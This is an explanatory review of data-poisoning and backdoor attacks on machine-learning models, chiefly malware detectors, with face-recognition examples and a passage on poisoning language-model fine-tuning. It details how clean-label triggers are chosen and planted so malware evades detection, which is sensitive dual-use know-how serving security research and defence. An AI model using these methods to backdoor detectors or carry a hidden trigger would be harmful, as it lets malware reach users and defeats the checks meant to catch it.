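# Data poisoning in malware detection, binary reverse engineering and autonomous driving

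## What data poisoning is and why security-critical systems attract it

Data poisoning corrupts a machine-learning model through the data it learns from. An attacker adds examples to the training data or alters existing ones, and the developers unknowingly train the model on them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguish this from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. A data poisoner needs only some influence over the training data, not access to the model or the computers that train it.

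Malware detectors decide whether a file is malicious. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that inspect a file without running it, so they can block it before it executes. Security companies often use these classifiers as the first line of defence on a user's machine.

Binary reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Analysts use neural networks to predict the names and types that compilation removed, and to predict whether two pieces of machine code do the same thing. Comparing code this way helps them quickly spot a known vulnerability in an unfamiliar program.

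In autonomous driving, neural networks use camera images and other sensor readings to build a representation of the road, predict where other road users will go, and in some designs choose the car's path. The car moves based on these outputs, so a mistake can hurt someone within seconds.

### Training, and where an attacker can interfere

Much of the learning in these systems is supervised, meaning that the model learns from examples paired with the right answers. The training set is a list of $N$ pairs, $D = \{(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)\}$. Each $x_i$ is a feature vector, the list of numbers that represents a file or a scene to the model, and each $y_i$ is a label such as "malicious" or "benign". The model is a function $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training repeatedly adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers move away from the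 labels. Developers then test the model on examples they held back from training. Its clean accuracy is the share of untampered examples it gets right.

Training does not account for where an example came from, so one planted by an attacker contributes to the loss in the same way as a legitimate one. If a false connection between input and label helps reduce the loss, the model will tend to learn it. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker supplied or altered.

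Evasion happens after training, when an attacker alters an input so that a finished, uncorrupted model gets it wrong. A criminal might, for example, modify a malicious file until a detector lets it through. Slipping files into the detector's next training set would instead be poisoning. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) distinguish the two by whether the attacker can influence the training data as well as the inputs at test time. Poisoning takes more work at the start, but it attracts attackers because, as Severi and colleagues point out, one successful poisoning can let many different malicious files through.

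### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is to lower the model's overall accuracy until it is unusable. In a 2008 example cited by Vassilev and colleagues, Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to reject legitimate messages. Attacks like this are fairly easy to notice because ordinary performance figures drop.

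A more careful attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen input and behave normally otherwise. This barely changes the model's measured performance, but the attacker has to know during training which input they will later want misclassified.

A backdoor removes that restriction. It is learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, a pattern the attacker can add, such as a patch on an image or an unusual combination of values in a file. The attacker places the trigger in some of the training examples and, once the model is deployed, adds it to any input that the model should get wrong. This requires influence over both the training data and the later inputs, a combination that Vassilev and colleagues found in no other kind of attack.

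Severi and colleagues write the goal as three conditions. Let $F$ be the model that clean data would have produced and $F_b$ the backdoored one. Let $X$ be ordinary inputs and $X_b$ inputs that carry the trigger. Then the attacker wants

$$F_b(X) = F(X), \qquad F(X_b) = y, \qquad F_b(X_b) = y_b \neq y.$$

The clean and backdoored models agree on ordinary inputs. On triggered inputs, the clean model would still give the correct answer $y$, while the backdoored model gives the attacker's answer $y_b$. In malware detection, $y$ is "malicious" and $y_b$ is always "benign". The clean model's correct answer on triggered inputs separates a backdoor from evasion, because if the trigger alone fooled the clean model, poisoning would be unnecessary.

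No real attack meets these conditions exactly, so researchers report two numbers. Clean accuracy measures how closely $F_b$ matches normal behavior on ordinary inputs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Either number means little without the other, since a detector that called every file benign would have a perfect attack success rate but would also miss all malware without the trigger.

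Attacks also differ in whether the poisoned examples are labeled correctly. In an altered-label attack, the poisoned examples have wrong labels. The simplest version is label flipping, where the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged and switches labels from "malicious" to "benign" or the reverse. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has its correct label, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

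Even correctly labelled training examples can do damage, as in a 2018 attack by Shafahi and colleagues that *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes. Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify one particular photograph of a cat as "dog". They change a real photograph of a dog very slightly, so that it still looks like a dog to a person but the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the cat. The altered photograph is correctly labelled "dog", but training on it expands the region the network classifies as "dog" until it includes the cat. The attack relied on full knowledge of the target model, which few outsiders have.

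Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples than attacks that alter labels, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but they assume a more realistic attacker. They are nearly the only option for malware, because antivirus engines generate most of the labels and an attacker who can submit a file generally can't control how those engines label it.

### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

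All of this fits one mathematical form, an optimisation with a second optimisation inside it. For the attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, Muñoz-González and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both give a version of

$$D_p^{\star} \in \arg\max_{D_p} \; L_{\text{out}}(D_{\text{val}}, \hat{\theta}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\theta} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{in}}(D \cup D_p, \theta).$$

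The part on the right is the developers' ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\hat{\theta}$ that minimize the training loss $L_{\text{in}}$ on the clean data $D$ and the poisoned examples $D_p$ combined. The part on the left is the attacker's choice of $D_p$. Of all the poisoned sets within reach, the attacker wants the one that gives the trained model the highest loss $L_{\text{out}}$ on clean validation data $D_{\text{val}}$.

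To target a single input $x_t$, the attacker instead minimises the loss on the pair $(x_t, y_{\text{adv}})$, where $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the wrong answer they want. (The formula in the survey by Zhao and colleagues has "max" here, but their explanation describes a minimisation, and only that makes sense.) To plant a backdoor, the attacker similarly minimises the loss on triggered inputs paired with the label $y_b$, while also keeping the loss on ordinary inputs low.

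The attacker's score depends on $D_p$ only through a complete training run, so checking whether a small change to one poisoned file helps would in principle require training the model again. Earlier work avoided this with a mathematical shortcut that suited simpler learning algorithms but failed for neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues retraced the training backwards, reconstructing each parameter update instead of storing it, to calculate how the final loss would respond to changes in the poisoned examples. They presented this as the first poisoning attack optimised directly against a neural network rather than a simpler substitute.

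An attacker seldom has $D$ or knows the exact training algorithm, and so has to substitute data from similar sources or a model of their own. The formula is therefore most useful for describing the worst case, which is the most damage an attacker could do with given knowledge and a given number of examples. Many successful attacks do not involve solving it.

### An early demonstration with faces

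In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) poisoned face recognition systems, of the kind that open office doors, without solving an optimisation problem. Their work appeared at about the same time as BadNets, which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Their threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can change, deliberately assumed a weak attacker. This attacker wanted the system to mistake one person for another, knew neither the network's design nor its training data, and could add only a few photographs. They had in mind someone inside a company's data-collection team. The attacker had to be able to name the photographs as well as upload them, because this was an altered-label attack, in which the added photographs carried false names.

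The dataset contained about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, and the clean network recognised 97.83% of test faces. In the simplest attack, the trigger was one photograph of a person. The researchers made five copies with slight random noise, labelled them as somebody else, and added them to the training set. They repeated this ten times with different choices, and each time the network misidentified the original photograph and all 20 new noisy copies as that other person. The attack success rate was therefore 100% at a poisoning rate below 0.001%, while clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. The result is striking but narrow, because the test images were near-duplicates of the poisoned ones. It doesn't establish that a new photograph of the same person would have worked.

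The pattern attack is more worrying. Its trigger was a pair of glasses, edited onto photographs of other people's faces so that the system would identify anyone wearing them as the target. With 57 poisoned photographs, about 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. A different pair of glasses did not trigger it. The researchers could also make the glasses faint in the training images, so that a person would be less likely to notice them, and use them at full strength afterwards. With faint glasses, 57 photographs were enough to pass 90% when the glasses were large purple sunglasses, but gave only 7.25% when they had thin black frames. Every pattern they tried passed 90% by 577 photographs, about 0.1% of the data.

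That 0.01% is a share of the whole data set, so it understates a little how concentrated the poison is under one name. Spread over 1,283 people, 600,000 images come to roughly 470 each, so 57 extra photographs under one name would be about a tenth of the training images for an average person.

Chen and colleagues then tested real glasses by photographing five friends from five angles, in a pair of sunglasses and in a pair of reading glasses. For each friend, the poisoned set contained 20 camera photographs of the other four and a varying number of edited images, because the attack needed both. With the sunglasses, the attack's success rate reached 100% for two friends after 40 poisoned samples, but stayed below that for the other three even at 200. The reading glasses worked less well, although after 80 samples the attack succeeded from at least one angle for every friend. These results show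 that an ordinary object can serve as a trigger, but each percentage is based on only five photographs, which is too few to show much about how reliably it works.

Clean accuracy held up, according to Zhao and colleagues, because deep networks have enough parameters to memorise unusual examples without losing much accuracy on the rest. In experiments they cite, networks fitted their training data perfectly even after researchers had replaced every label at random, which takes far more capacity than memorising a few dozen people in odd glasses.

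These are old results on small networks, but newer evidence suggests that larger data sets don't dilute the poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on fine-tuning, the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. On sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, though the poisoning rate fell from several percent to less than a tenth of one percent. The training settings made a larger difference. On the smallest set, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters. If the same holds for other models, the number of poisoned examples is a better guide to the danger than their share. These language-model experiments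 don't show whether it holds for a malware classifier trained on tens of millions of files.

### Why some uses attract poisoners

Most trained models are not worth poisoning. Here, a use counts as security-critical when someone gains from a specific error, the model's decision takes effect before a person checks it, and the training data come from sources an attacker can influence.

Malware detection has all of these properties to a high degree. Malware authors have a direct financial reason to want one particular mistake, over and over. The detector gives its verdict before the file runs, and no analyst reviews it. Severi and colleagues say that a good classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, and companies get many of them from crowdsourced feeds to which attackers can also submit. These properties help explain why the earliest poisoning attack that Vassilev and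 colleagues list, from 2006, was against a system that wrote signatures for computer worms. They also record real attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in several campaigns to mislead the filter so that later malicious messages would get past it.

Security systems also learn continually because attackers keep changing their methods. The resulting change in the data, called concept drift, makes a trained model less accurate, and the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data. Each retraining gives attackers another chance to poison the model. Muñoz-González and colleagues mention PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that invited users to confirm or dispute its verdicts. A patient user could have fed it wrong answers. Operators of industrial plants similarly retrain their attack detectors on readings from the running plant. An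 attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector that such signals are normal.

Autonomous driving and reverse engineering are less natural targets for poisoning than malware detection. A car acts on its network's output faster than any passenger could check it, and fleets gather their data on public roads, where anyone can put up a sign or drive past. But it is less clear who would profit from a specific driving error. The plausible attackers are people who want a crash or leverage over a manufacturer, and there are presumably fewer of them than malware authors. In reverse engineering, the author of a malicious or vulnerable program has a clear motive to make analysts misread it, and the training programs often come from public sources to which anyone can contribute. However, a human analyst usually reads the model's suggestion before acting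 on it. The risk grows as organisations let these tools sort programs automatically and review only the ones the tools flag.

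## How neural networks detect malware

When someone opens a program that Microsoft Defender Antivirus has never seen before, small machine-learning models on the device check the file first. Microsoft says these models reach a verdict within milliseconds and that some specialise in particular file types. Defender also analyses how programs behave once they run. If the local checks are inconclusive, Defender sends metadata about the file to a cloud service, which Microsoft says can often decide from the metadata alone. Otherwise, the device can upload the file itself, and the service runs it in isolation and passes it through further models. Microsoft says Defender can briefly delay opening the file until there is a verdict.

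Several models and rules therefore contribute to one decision, an arrangement Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) described as layered. If an attacker has poisoned one layer, another may still catch the file. Most published research consists of experiments on a single model, which don't account for this protection.

### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file, usually in a virtual machine, and records its behavior, such as the operating-system functions it calls and the internet addresses it contacts.

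*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) describes practical problems with detecting malware by running a program in a virtual machine and watching its behaviour. This method takes a lot of computing power. Some malware can detect that it is running in an analysis environment and behave harmlessly there. The virtual machine may also differ from the computers the malware was written for, so that the harmful behaviour never appears.

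Static analysis requires fewer resources than dynamic analysis, but it works poorly on packed programs, in which most of the code is compressed or encrypted until the program runs. Malware authors pack their files to hinder analysis, but many legitimate developers pack theirs too, so a detector that treats every packed file as malicious will raise many false alarms.

### EMBER and hand-built features

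A static detector needs to turn a file into numbers, and experts usually decide in advance what to measure. The best-known public example of this approach is EMBER, a data set that Anderson and Roth (2018) built from 1.1 million Windows programs. Its first version represents each file as a feature vector of 2,351 numbers.

The numbers come from eight groups of measurements. Software extracts five of them by parsing the file's structure. These cover the contents of the file's headers, the functions it imports from other libraries, the functions it exports, the properties of the sections that hold its code and data, and general facts such as its size. The other three, which don't use this structure, are counts of how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, measures of how random different stretches of the file look, and a summary of its readable text, including the number of web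 addresses.

The standard measure of randomness is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of bytes with value $b$. It runs from 0, when every byte is the same, to 8, when all values are equally common. Compressed and encrypted data come close to 8, so high entropy often indicates packing.

Imported functions are harder to represent, because there is no fixed list of them and every vector must have the same length. Anderson and Roth used a hash function to assign each name to one of 1,024 positions in the vector. Different names sometimes share a position, which loses a little information. Another 256 positions record the libraries, so imports account for more than half of the vector.

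Anderson and Roth then used gradient boosting to train an ensemble of decision trees rather than a neural network. A decision tree sorts files through a series of tests on their features, and in gradient boosting each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model gives each file a score between 0 and 1, and files that score above a chosen threshold count as malicious. At a threshold of 0.871, the model caught 92.99% of the malware in the test set, with a false positive rate (the share of benign files it wrongly flagged) below 0.1%. Allowing a false positive rate of 1% raised detection to 98.2%.

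Neural networks can use the same features. Severi and colleagues trained a four-layer network that wrongly flagged 0.67% of benign files and missed 1.11% of malware. Their tree ensemble, which had the same settings as Anderson and Roth's, wrongly flagged 1.12% of benign files and missed 1.67% of malware. The network was more accurate, but not by enough to make tree ensembles obsolete.

These results are for files from 2017 and earlier. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor data set with more than 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. It covers Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs as well as three kinds of Windows program. The vector grew from 2,381 numbers in the second version to 2,568, with new features such as digital signatures and the warnings that malformed files produce during parsing. A basic tree ensemble detected 94.48% of the malware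 at a 1% false positive rate. That is lower than the 98.2% from 2018, but the first EMBER counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products had flagged it, and Anderson and Roth themselves called the data set relatively easy.

### Learning from raw bytes

Features like these take expert work to design and maintain. Raff and colleagues wanted a neural network to learn its own features. Their network, MalConv, was the first to detect malware from the raw bytes of whole programs, up to about two million bytes each.

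MalConv first replaces each byte with a short list of learned numbers. This is necessary because byte values have no natural order of meaning: 65 might be a letter in one place and part of an instruction in another. It then divides the file into blocks of 500 bytes and applies 128 learned filters to each block. Leaving out constant terms, the output for filter $k$ is

$$h_k = \max_t \; (w_k \cdot x_t)\,\sigma(v_k \cdot x_t),$$

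where $x_t$ is block $t$ in its converted form and $w_k$ and $v_k$ are learned weights. The first factor measures how well the block matches a pattern. The second, which the function $\sigma$ keeps between 0 and 1, controls how much of that match gets through. Taking the maximum keeps only the strongest response in the entire file, and a final part of the network turns the 128 results into a verdict.

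Taking the maximum makes a pattern count equally wherever it appears. This suits programs, whose parts can be rearranged without changing what they do, and helps detect malware hidden in an otherwise normal program, where only a few blocks are suspicious. It also lets an attacker affect the verdict by planting a short pattern almost anywhere in the program.

MalConv, trained on two million files, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and benign files) of 94.0% on publicly available files and 90.9% on files from an antivirus company. Raff and colleagues avoided training on the public set because its benign files came mostly from a clean Windows installation. In earlier work, models trained on such files had learned to recognise files from Microsoft instead of benign files. The models learned this accidental connection in the same way they would learn one planted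 by an attacker.

When Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the programs behind EMBER, it caught 92.2% of malware at a false positive rate below 0.1%, slightly less than the tree ensemble trained on hand-built features. MalConv took ten days to train on two graphics processors, compared with three hours for the trees.

Attackers could also evade a detector that read only the first two million bytes of a file by putting the malicious code after that point. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) removed the limit. Training needs only the block that produces each filter's maximum value, so the computer can find those blocks first and discard the rest. The paper also added a mechanism for relating distant parts of a file. Encryption code, for example, is more suspicious in a program that also accesses the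 user's files.

Recent work mostly replaces the filters with transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) reports a transformer with 98.35% accuracy and a false positive rate of 1.94%, compared with 3.56% for MalConv on the same files. All the networks in this comparison used only the first 50,000 bytes of each file. Elsewhere the paper gives the accuracy at that length as 98.13%, so small differences shouldn't carry much weight. On files with an entropy between 7 and 8, the transformer missed only 0.08% of malware but wrongly flagged 14.24% of benign files, which suggests that it had largely learned to treat packed files as malicious.

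### Android apps

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes three feature sets that Android researchers rely on heavily. Drebin, the simplest, is a long list of ones and zeros that records which permissions an app requests, which system functions it calls and which network addresses it contains.

MaMaDroid instead captures the order of the calls. It groups system functions into packages or broader families and estimates how often a call to one group follows a call to another. Each feature is $P_{ij} = n_{ij} / \sum_k n_{ik}$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times group $j$ comes directly after group $i$. Grouping should make the features less sensitive to changes in individual functions. MalScan builds a graph of which functions call which others and calculates how central each function is, using measures from social network analysis.

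Developers can feed any of these feature sets to a neural network or to a simpler model. Severi and colleagues used Drebin features with a linear classifier, which adds up the weights of the features present in an app. The classifier flagged 0.26% of benign apps as malicious and missed 7.6% of malicious ones.

### What security products use

Commercial products rely on neural networks less than the research might suggest. Kaspersky's *Machine Learning for Malware Detection* describes checking files before they run by combining an ensemble of decision trees with similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar short codes. Deep learning is used after the program starts. In 2018 Kaspersky listed a deep network for execution logs as a prototype, and its *Machine learning in cybersecurity* describes compact networks that analyse behaviour directly on users' machines.

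Neural networks did not have the decisive role at Microsoft either. *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes how other classifiers blocked the file at first sight and deep networks then identified its malware family. Raw-byte networks have been tested against a production system at least once. Raff and colleagues report in their 2020 paper that researchers at the antivirus company Avast found that such a network came close to the hand-built features of their own classifier, and that combining the two improved accuracy by 4%.

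Several of these documents are eight or more years old, and vendors may have changed their systems since. Some newer systems use language-model agents that reverse engineer a file before classifying it. The choice between decision trees and neural networks matters less for poisoning than it might seem, because both learn from the same labelled files.

### Where the labels come from

Companies often supplement the labelled files they buy from crowdsourced platforms with a smaller collection that their own staff have checked. They then extract features, train the model and send it to customers. Severi and colleagues point out that screening the purchased files is slow, specialised work, and that there are far too many for people to examine each one.

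VirusTotal is the best-known of these platforms. It scans every submitted file with over 70 antivirus engines and keeps a copy. Researchers label a file malicious if more than a set number of engines flag it. Many of those engines rely on signatures, which are fingerprints or fragments of known malware, so a new model trained on these labels partly learns to reproduce older detectors' results. Lan and colleagues show that attackers can exploit this by making the engines flag harmless apps.

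There is no agreed threshold for how many antivirus engines must flag a file before it is labeled malicious. The first EMBER required more than 40, but Joyce and colleagues required only five. They counted only engines without known links to each other, because some vendors license another company's engine or share data, and their engines may therefore make the same mistakes. They labeled a file benign only if no engine flagged it in a new scan at least 30 days after its first submission. They left out files in between, so their benchmark omits some of the files that are hardest to label.

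The wait matters because first verdicts can be wrong. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no engine detected at first but that enough engines flagged later for the files to count as malicious. A company that trained its model on the first day's verdicts would have labeled these files benign. Waiting a month gives better labels, but by then the newest training files are a month old.

### Concept drift and retraining

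Old data are a problem because of concept drift, the change in files over time. Malware authors cause only part of this change, since ordinary developers also adopt new tools and libraries. To keep up, antivirus companies either retrain the detector on newly collected files or fine-tune the existing one, as *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes.

It is less clear how quickly a detector goes out of date. Joyce and colleagues trained a model on 52 weeks of files, tested it on files from the following 12 weeks, and found that it remained accurate. They also tested it on 2,709 files from 75 malware families that were absent from the training data. It scored 0.90 on these files, compared with above 0.99 on the full test set. The score combines the share of malware the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

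They conclude that detectors handle new versions of known malware well and struggle with new families. That is plausible, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. This score tends to fall when malware is rarer, even if the model is equally good, and malware made up half of the full test set but less than 1% of the new-family test. The initially undetected files are stronger evidence of a weakness. The model scored only 0.57 on the test containing them, even though they made up about 2% of it, which should have made it easier than the new-family test.

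### Why false alarms matter so much

Malware is much rarer on most computers than in any of these data sets. Suppose a company uses the unpoisoned tree ensemble from Severi and colleagues to scan one million files, of which 0.1% are malicious. The model has a false negative rate of 1.67%, so it catches about 983 of the 1,000 malicious files. It also has a false positive rate of 1.12%, which produces 11,189 false alarms from the 999,000 benign files, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

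In general, if $\pi$ is the share of files that are malicious, $\alpha$ the false positive rate and $\beta$ the false negative rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

On the EMBER test set, where $\pi$ is one half, almost 99% of the same model's alarms are correct. When $\pi$ is 0.001, benign files so outnumber malicious ones that the share of correct alarms depends mostly on $\alpha$. Detecting every malicious file would add only 17 correct alarms to the 983 and leave all 11,189 false alarms.

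With an illustrative malware share of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten. Joyce and colleagues likewise say many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%, and Kaspersky lists an extremely low rate among its requirements. Other layers of a product can correct some of the errors, but a false alarm can still block software that a business depends on, and Raff and colleagues note that an analyst may need more than ten hours to characterise a single program.

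Vendors therefore set the threshold high and accept that some malware will get through. With its threshold set to keep false positives below 0.1%, Anderson and Roth's model missed about 7% of the malware in its test set. A high threshold also helps attackers. The model flagged only files scoring above 0.871, so a backdoor could get malware past it by lowering the score to 0.8, without making the file look harmless.

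## Planting a backdoor in a malware detector without changing labels

An attacker who submits files to a platform such as VirusTotal can't choose their labels. If the attacker added a trigger to malware, the platform's antivirus engines would flag most of the files, and a detector trained on them would learn that the trigger indicates malware. In a clean-label attack, the attacker instead adds the trigger to harmless programs, which the engines correctly label as benign, and waits for security companies to train detectors on them. After a company releases its retrained detector, the attacker adds the same trigger to malware so that the detector will classify it as benign.

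Research on image recognition often assumes a stronger attacker, who runs the training or supplies a finished model for others to adapt. Severi and colleagues think this is unlikely for malware detection, because security companies avoid risk and keep control of their own training.

### Why harmless files can teach a false rule

The attack works even though the poisoned programs are harmless and the training data contains no malware labeled as benign.

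A simplified detector helps to explain it. Suppose the detector adds up weights for the patterns it finds in a file and converts the total into a score $p$ between 0 (benign) and 1 (malicious). Let $w$ be the weight it gives the trigger. With the usual loss for this kind of model, one step of training changes $w$ in proportion to

$$\Delta w \propto \sum_{i \in T} (y_i - p_i),$$

where $T$ is the set of training files that contain the trigger and $y_i$ is 1 for malware and 0 for benign files. A harmless file with the trigger lowers $w$ in proportion to the file's current score. A malicious file that happens to contain the same pattern raises $w$ again. If $w$ becomes negative enough, the trigger will outweigh the evidence against any malware the attacker later adds it to.

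The attacker should therefore choose a pattern that malware rarely contains, so that few examples raise the weight again. The harmless files also work better if the detector gives them high malware scores, because a file that scores 0.85 lowers the weight 85 times as much as one that scores 0.01. Real detectors are more complicated, but most of the attacks below exploit one or both of these effects.

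### Choosing the trigger

Severi and colleagues concentrated on the trigger. They wanted a method that would work on any model, so they used SHAP, a technique that divides a model's output for one file among the file's features. SHAP approximates the model with a simple sum,

$$g(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j} \phi_j x_j,$$

where $\phi_j$ measures the contribution of feature $j$. A positive contribution pushes the verdict towards malicious and a negative one towards benign. Adding up the contributions over many files shows which features influence the model most, and in which direction.

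The researchers tried two strategies. In the independent strategy, the attacker takes the most influential features, whether they push the detector toward malicious or benign, and gives each one a value that is rare or that doesn't clearly indicate either class. Because the attacker picks each value separately, the combination soon stops resembling any real program. After three or four features, no other file in the data had the same combination.

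The combined strategy hides the trigger by building it from values common in benign files. The attacker picks the feature and value most typical of harmless programs, discards every file without that value, and repeats the search on the rest, so each new value occurs alongside the earlier ones in real files. Even when the trigger used 32 features, hundreds or thousands of ordinary files matched it, which made the poisoned files much harder to filter out in the researchers' defence tests.

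Severi and colleagues tested both on the first EMBER data set, whose 600,000 labelled training files are half malicious and half benign. They measured the detector's accuracy on malware carrying the trigger, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Against the LightGBM tree ensemble, the best independent strategy cut accuracy to 2.8% using 8 of the 2,351 features and 6,000 poisoned files (a 1% poisoning rate). With 1,500 poisoned files, accuracy was 31%, but doubling the trigger to 16 features reduced it to 2.5%, so a larger trigger could make up for fewer files. Accuracy on files without the trigger changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

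The neural network needed larger triggers. At a 1% poisoning rate, the combined strategy reduced accuracy to 5.05% with a 32-feature trigger and to 0.75% with a 128-feature one. Adding more poisoned files had little effect. With a 16-feature trigger, going from 3,000 poisoned files to 12,000 lowered accuracy only from 11.7% to 10.6%.

One likely reason is that part of this effect was evasion, because a trigger made of typical benign values makes malware look harmless whether or not anyone has poisoned the model. Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, rebuilt the combined strategy and tried its triggers on a similar network that they had not poisoned. With 16-feature triggers, this clean network missed about four in five malicious files. Severi and colleagues' figures for the combined strategy therefore overstate what the poisoning itself achieved against a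 neural network. The independent strategy doesn't have this problem, since the clean network caught all malware carrying that strategy's triggers.

The attacker did not need full knowledge of the detector. When Severi and colleagues designed a trigger on the neural network and used it against the tree ensemble, accuracy on triggered malware still fell by about 82 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate. Designing the trigger with only a fifth of the training data changed the result by about 4 points.

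### From a feature vector to a working program

In all of these experiments, the researchers edited feature vectors directly. A real attacker has to submit a program that still runs after the changes, and some feature vectors don't correspond to any program that anyone could build.

EMBER's hashed features are difficult to set, because an attacker can't easily work backwards from a desired number to the names that would produce it. Leaving them out reduced the 2,351 features to 35. Many of those depend on each other, since one change to a file's structure can alter several counts at once, so Severi and colleagues kept only 17 that they could set reliably. Even then, some changes work in only one direction. An attacker can make a file larger, for example, but usually can't make it smaller without breaking it. Windows programs are plentiful, so the researchers discarded files that couldn't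 carry the trigger.

With these 17 features and a 1% poisoning rate, the attack became much weaker. On triggered malware, the independent strategy reduced the tree ensemble's accuracy to between 56% and 59% and, with rare values, the neural network's to 41%. The combined strategy, whose triggers were the hardest to find, was the least effective once the attacker had to build real programs, leaving the two models with accuracies of 83% and 85%.

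Severi and colleagues also limited what the attacker knew. An attacker who could only query the tree ensemble reduced its accuracy to 44.62%. They describe this attacker as slightly weaker than one with full access, but the same strategy with full access reduced accuracy to 55.8% in their defence tests, so the gap between the two is probably no larger than the variation between experiments. When the attacker designed the trigger on a substitute model, accuracy fell to 54.53% for the tree ensemble and 56.76% for the network. The weakest attacker, who had a substitute model and a fifth of the data, used the combined strategy and lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate and 40 points at 4%.

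These are still serious failures for a security product. A detector that catches only 45% of triggered malware lets through more than half of what the attacker sends. But detectors did far worse in the unrestricted experiments, whose results people tend to remember, and missed nearly all triggered malware.

The researchers then tested whether the modified programs worked by trying to add each model's trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and running the results in an isolated environment. About a quarter to a third of the attempts failed, nearly always because the file was already too large. All the harmless programs that accepted the trigger still looked harmless, which is essential to a clean-label attack. Only 61% to 66% of the modified malware still behaved maliciously. Overall, up to 75% of the harmless programs and 47% of the malware were usable. These rates are high enough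 for an attacker, since poisoning takes relatively few files and a malware author can write new malware with the trigger in mind.

The method also worked on other file types. For Android apps, Severi and colleagues only added entries to the lists of hardware and permissions that an app declares, because adding entries can't remove anything the app needs. With a trigger of 30 such features and a 2% poisoning rate, a linear classifier's accuracy on malware containing the trigger fell to 42.9%. For PDF files, accuracy fell to 21.09% at a 1.5% poisoning rate, although results varied widely between runs at lower rates.

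### Fewer files, better chosen

Severi and colleagues had picked the files to poison at random. Tian and colleagues found that an attacker who chooses them carefully needs far fewer. Most harmless programs have many features that mark them as harmless, so a detector can learn their labels without using the trigger. Tian and colleagues looked for harmless programs with few such features.

For each benign file $z$ they calculated a number $\alpha_z$ that measures how badly the file fits the benign class, using a model that had not trained on that file. They then computed

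$$P_z = \frac{|\{j : \alpha_j \ge \alpha_z\}|}{|B|},$$

the share of the benign files $B$ that fit at least as badly. They poisoned only files with $P_z$ below 0.01, roughly the most unusual 1%. For the trigger, they looked for features where almost every file has a similar value, which leaves the rest of the range nearly empty. Their measure was the variation ratio, $1 - f_m/N$, where $f_m$ is the number of files in the most crowded part of the range and $N$ is the total number. A low ratio means that the values outside the crowded part are rare, so few other files contradict what the poison teaches.

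On EMBER, 30 poisoned files and a 4-feature trigger reduced a neural network's accuracy on malware containing the trigger to 0.22%, and a 16-feature trigger reduced it to 0.013%. Tian and colleagues describe 30 files as 0.01% of the benign class, which makes them 0.005% of the whole training set. Accuracy on files without the trigger stayed at about 99.3%. Before poisoning, the network caught all malware with these triggers, so the triggers alone did not cause the misses. In one experiment, a single poisoned file was enough to plant a backdoor.

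Carefully choosing which files to poison made other triggers more effective too. Tian and colleagues tested one of Severi and colleagues' 8-feature triggers with 300 poisoned files. The detector's accuracy fell to 14.7% when they chose benign files by their overall similarity to malware, and to 1.5% when they chose the most unusual benign files.

More poison could weaken the attack. When Tian and colleagues added more typical harmless files, the backdoor tended to become less successful. They argue that these files do little to make the model rely on the trigger. Severi and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. With a 16-feature independent trigger, their neural network's accuracy under attack rose from 21% to 54% as they increased the poison from 3,000 files to 12,000. The number or share of poisoned files is therefore a poor way to judge a clean-label attack unless one also knows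 which files they are.

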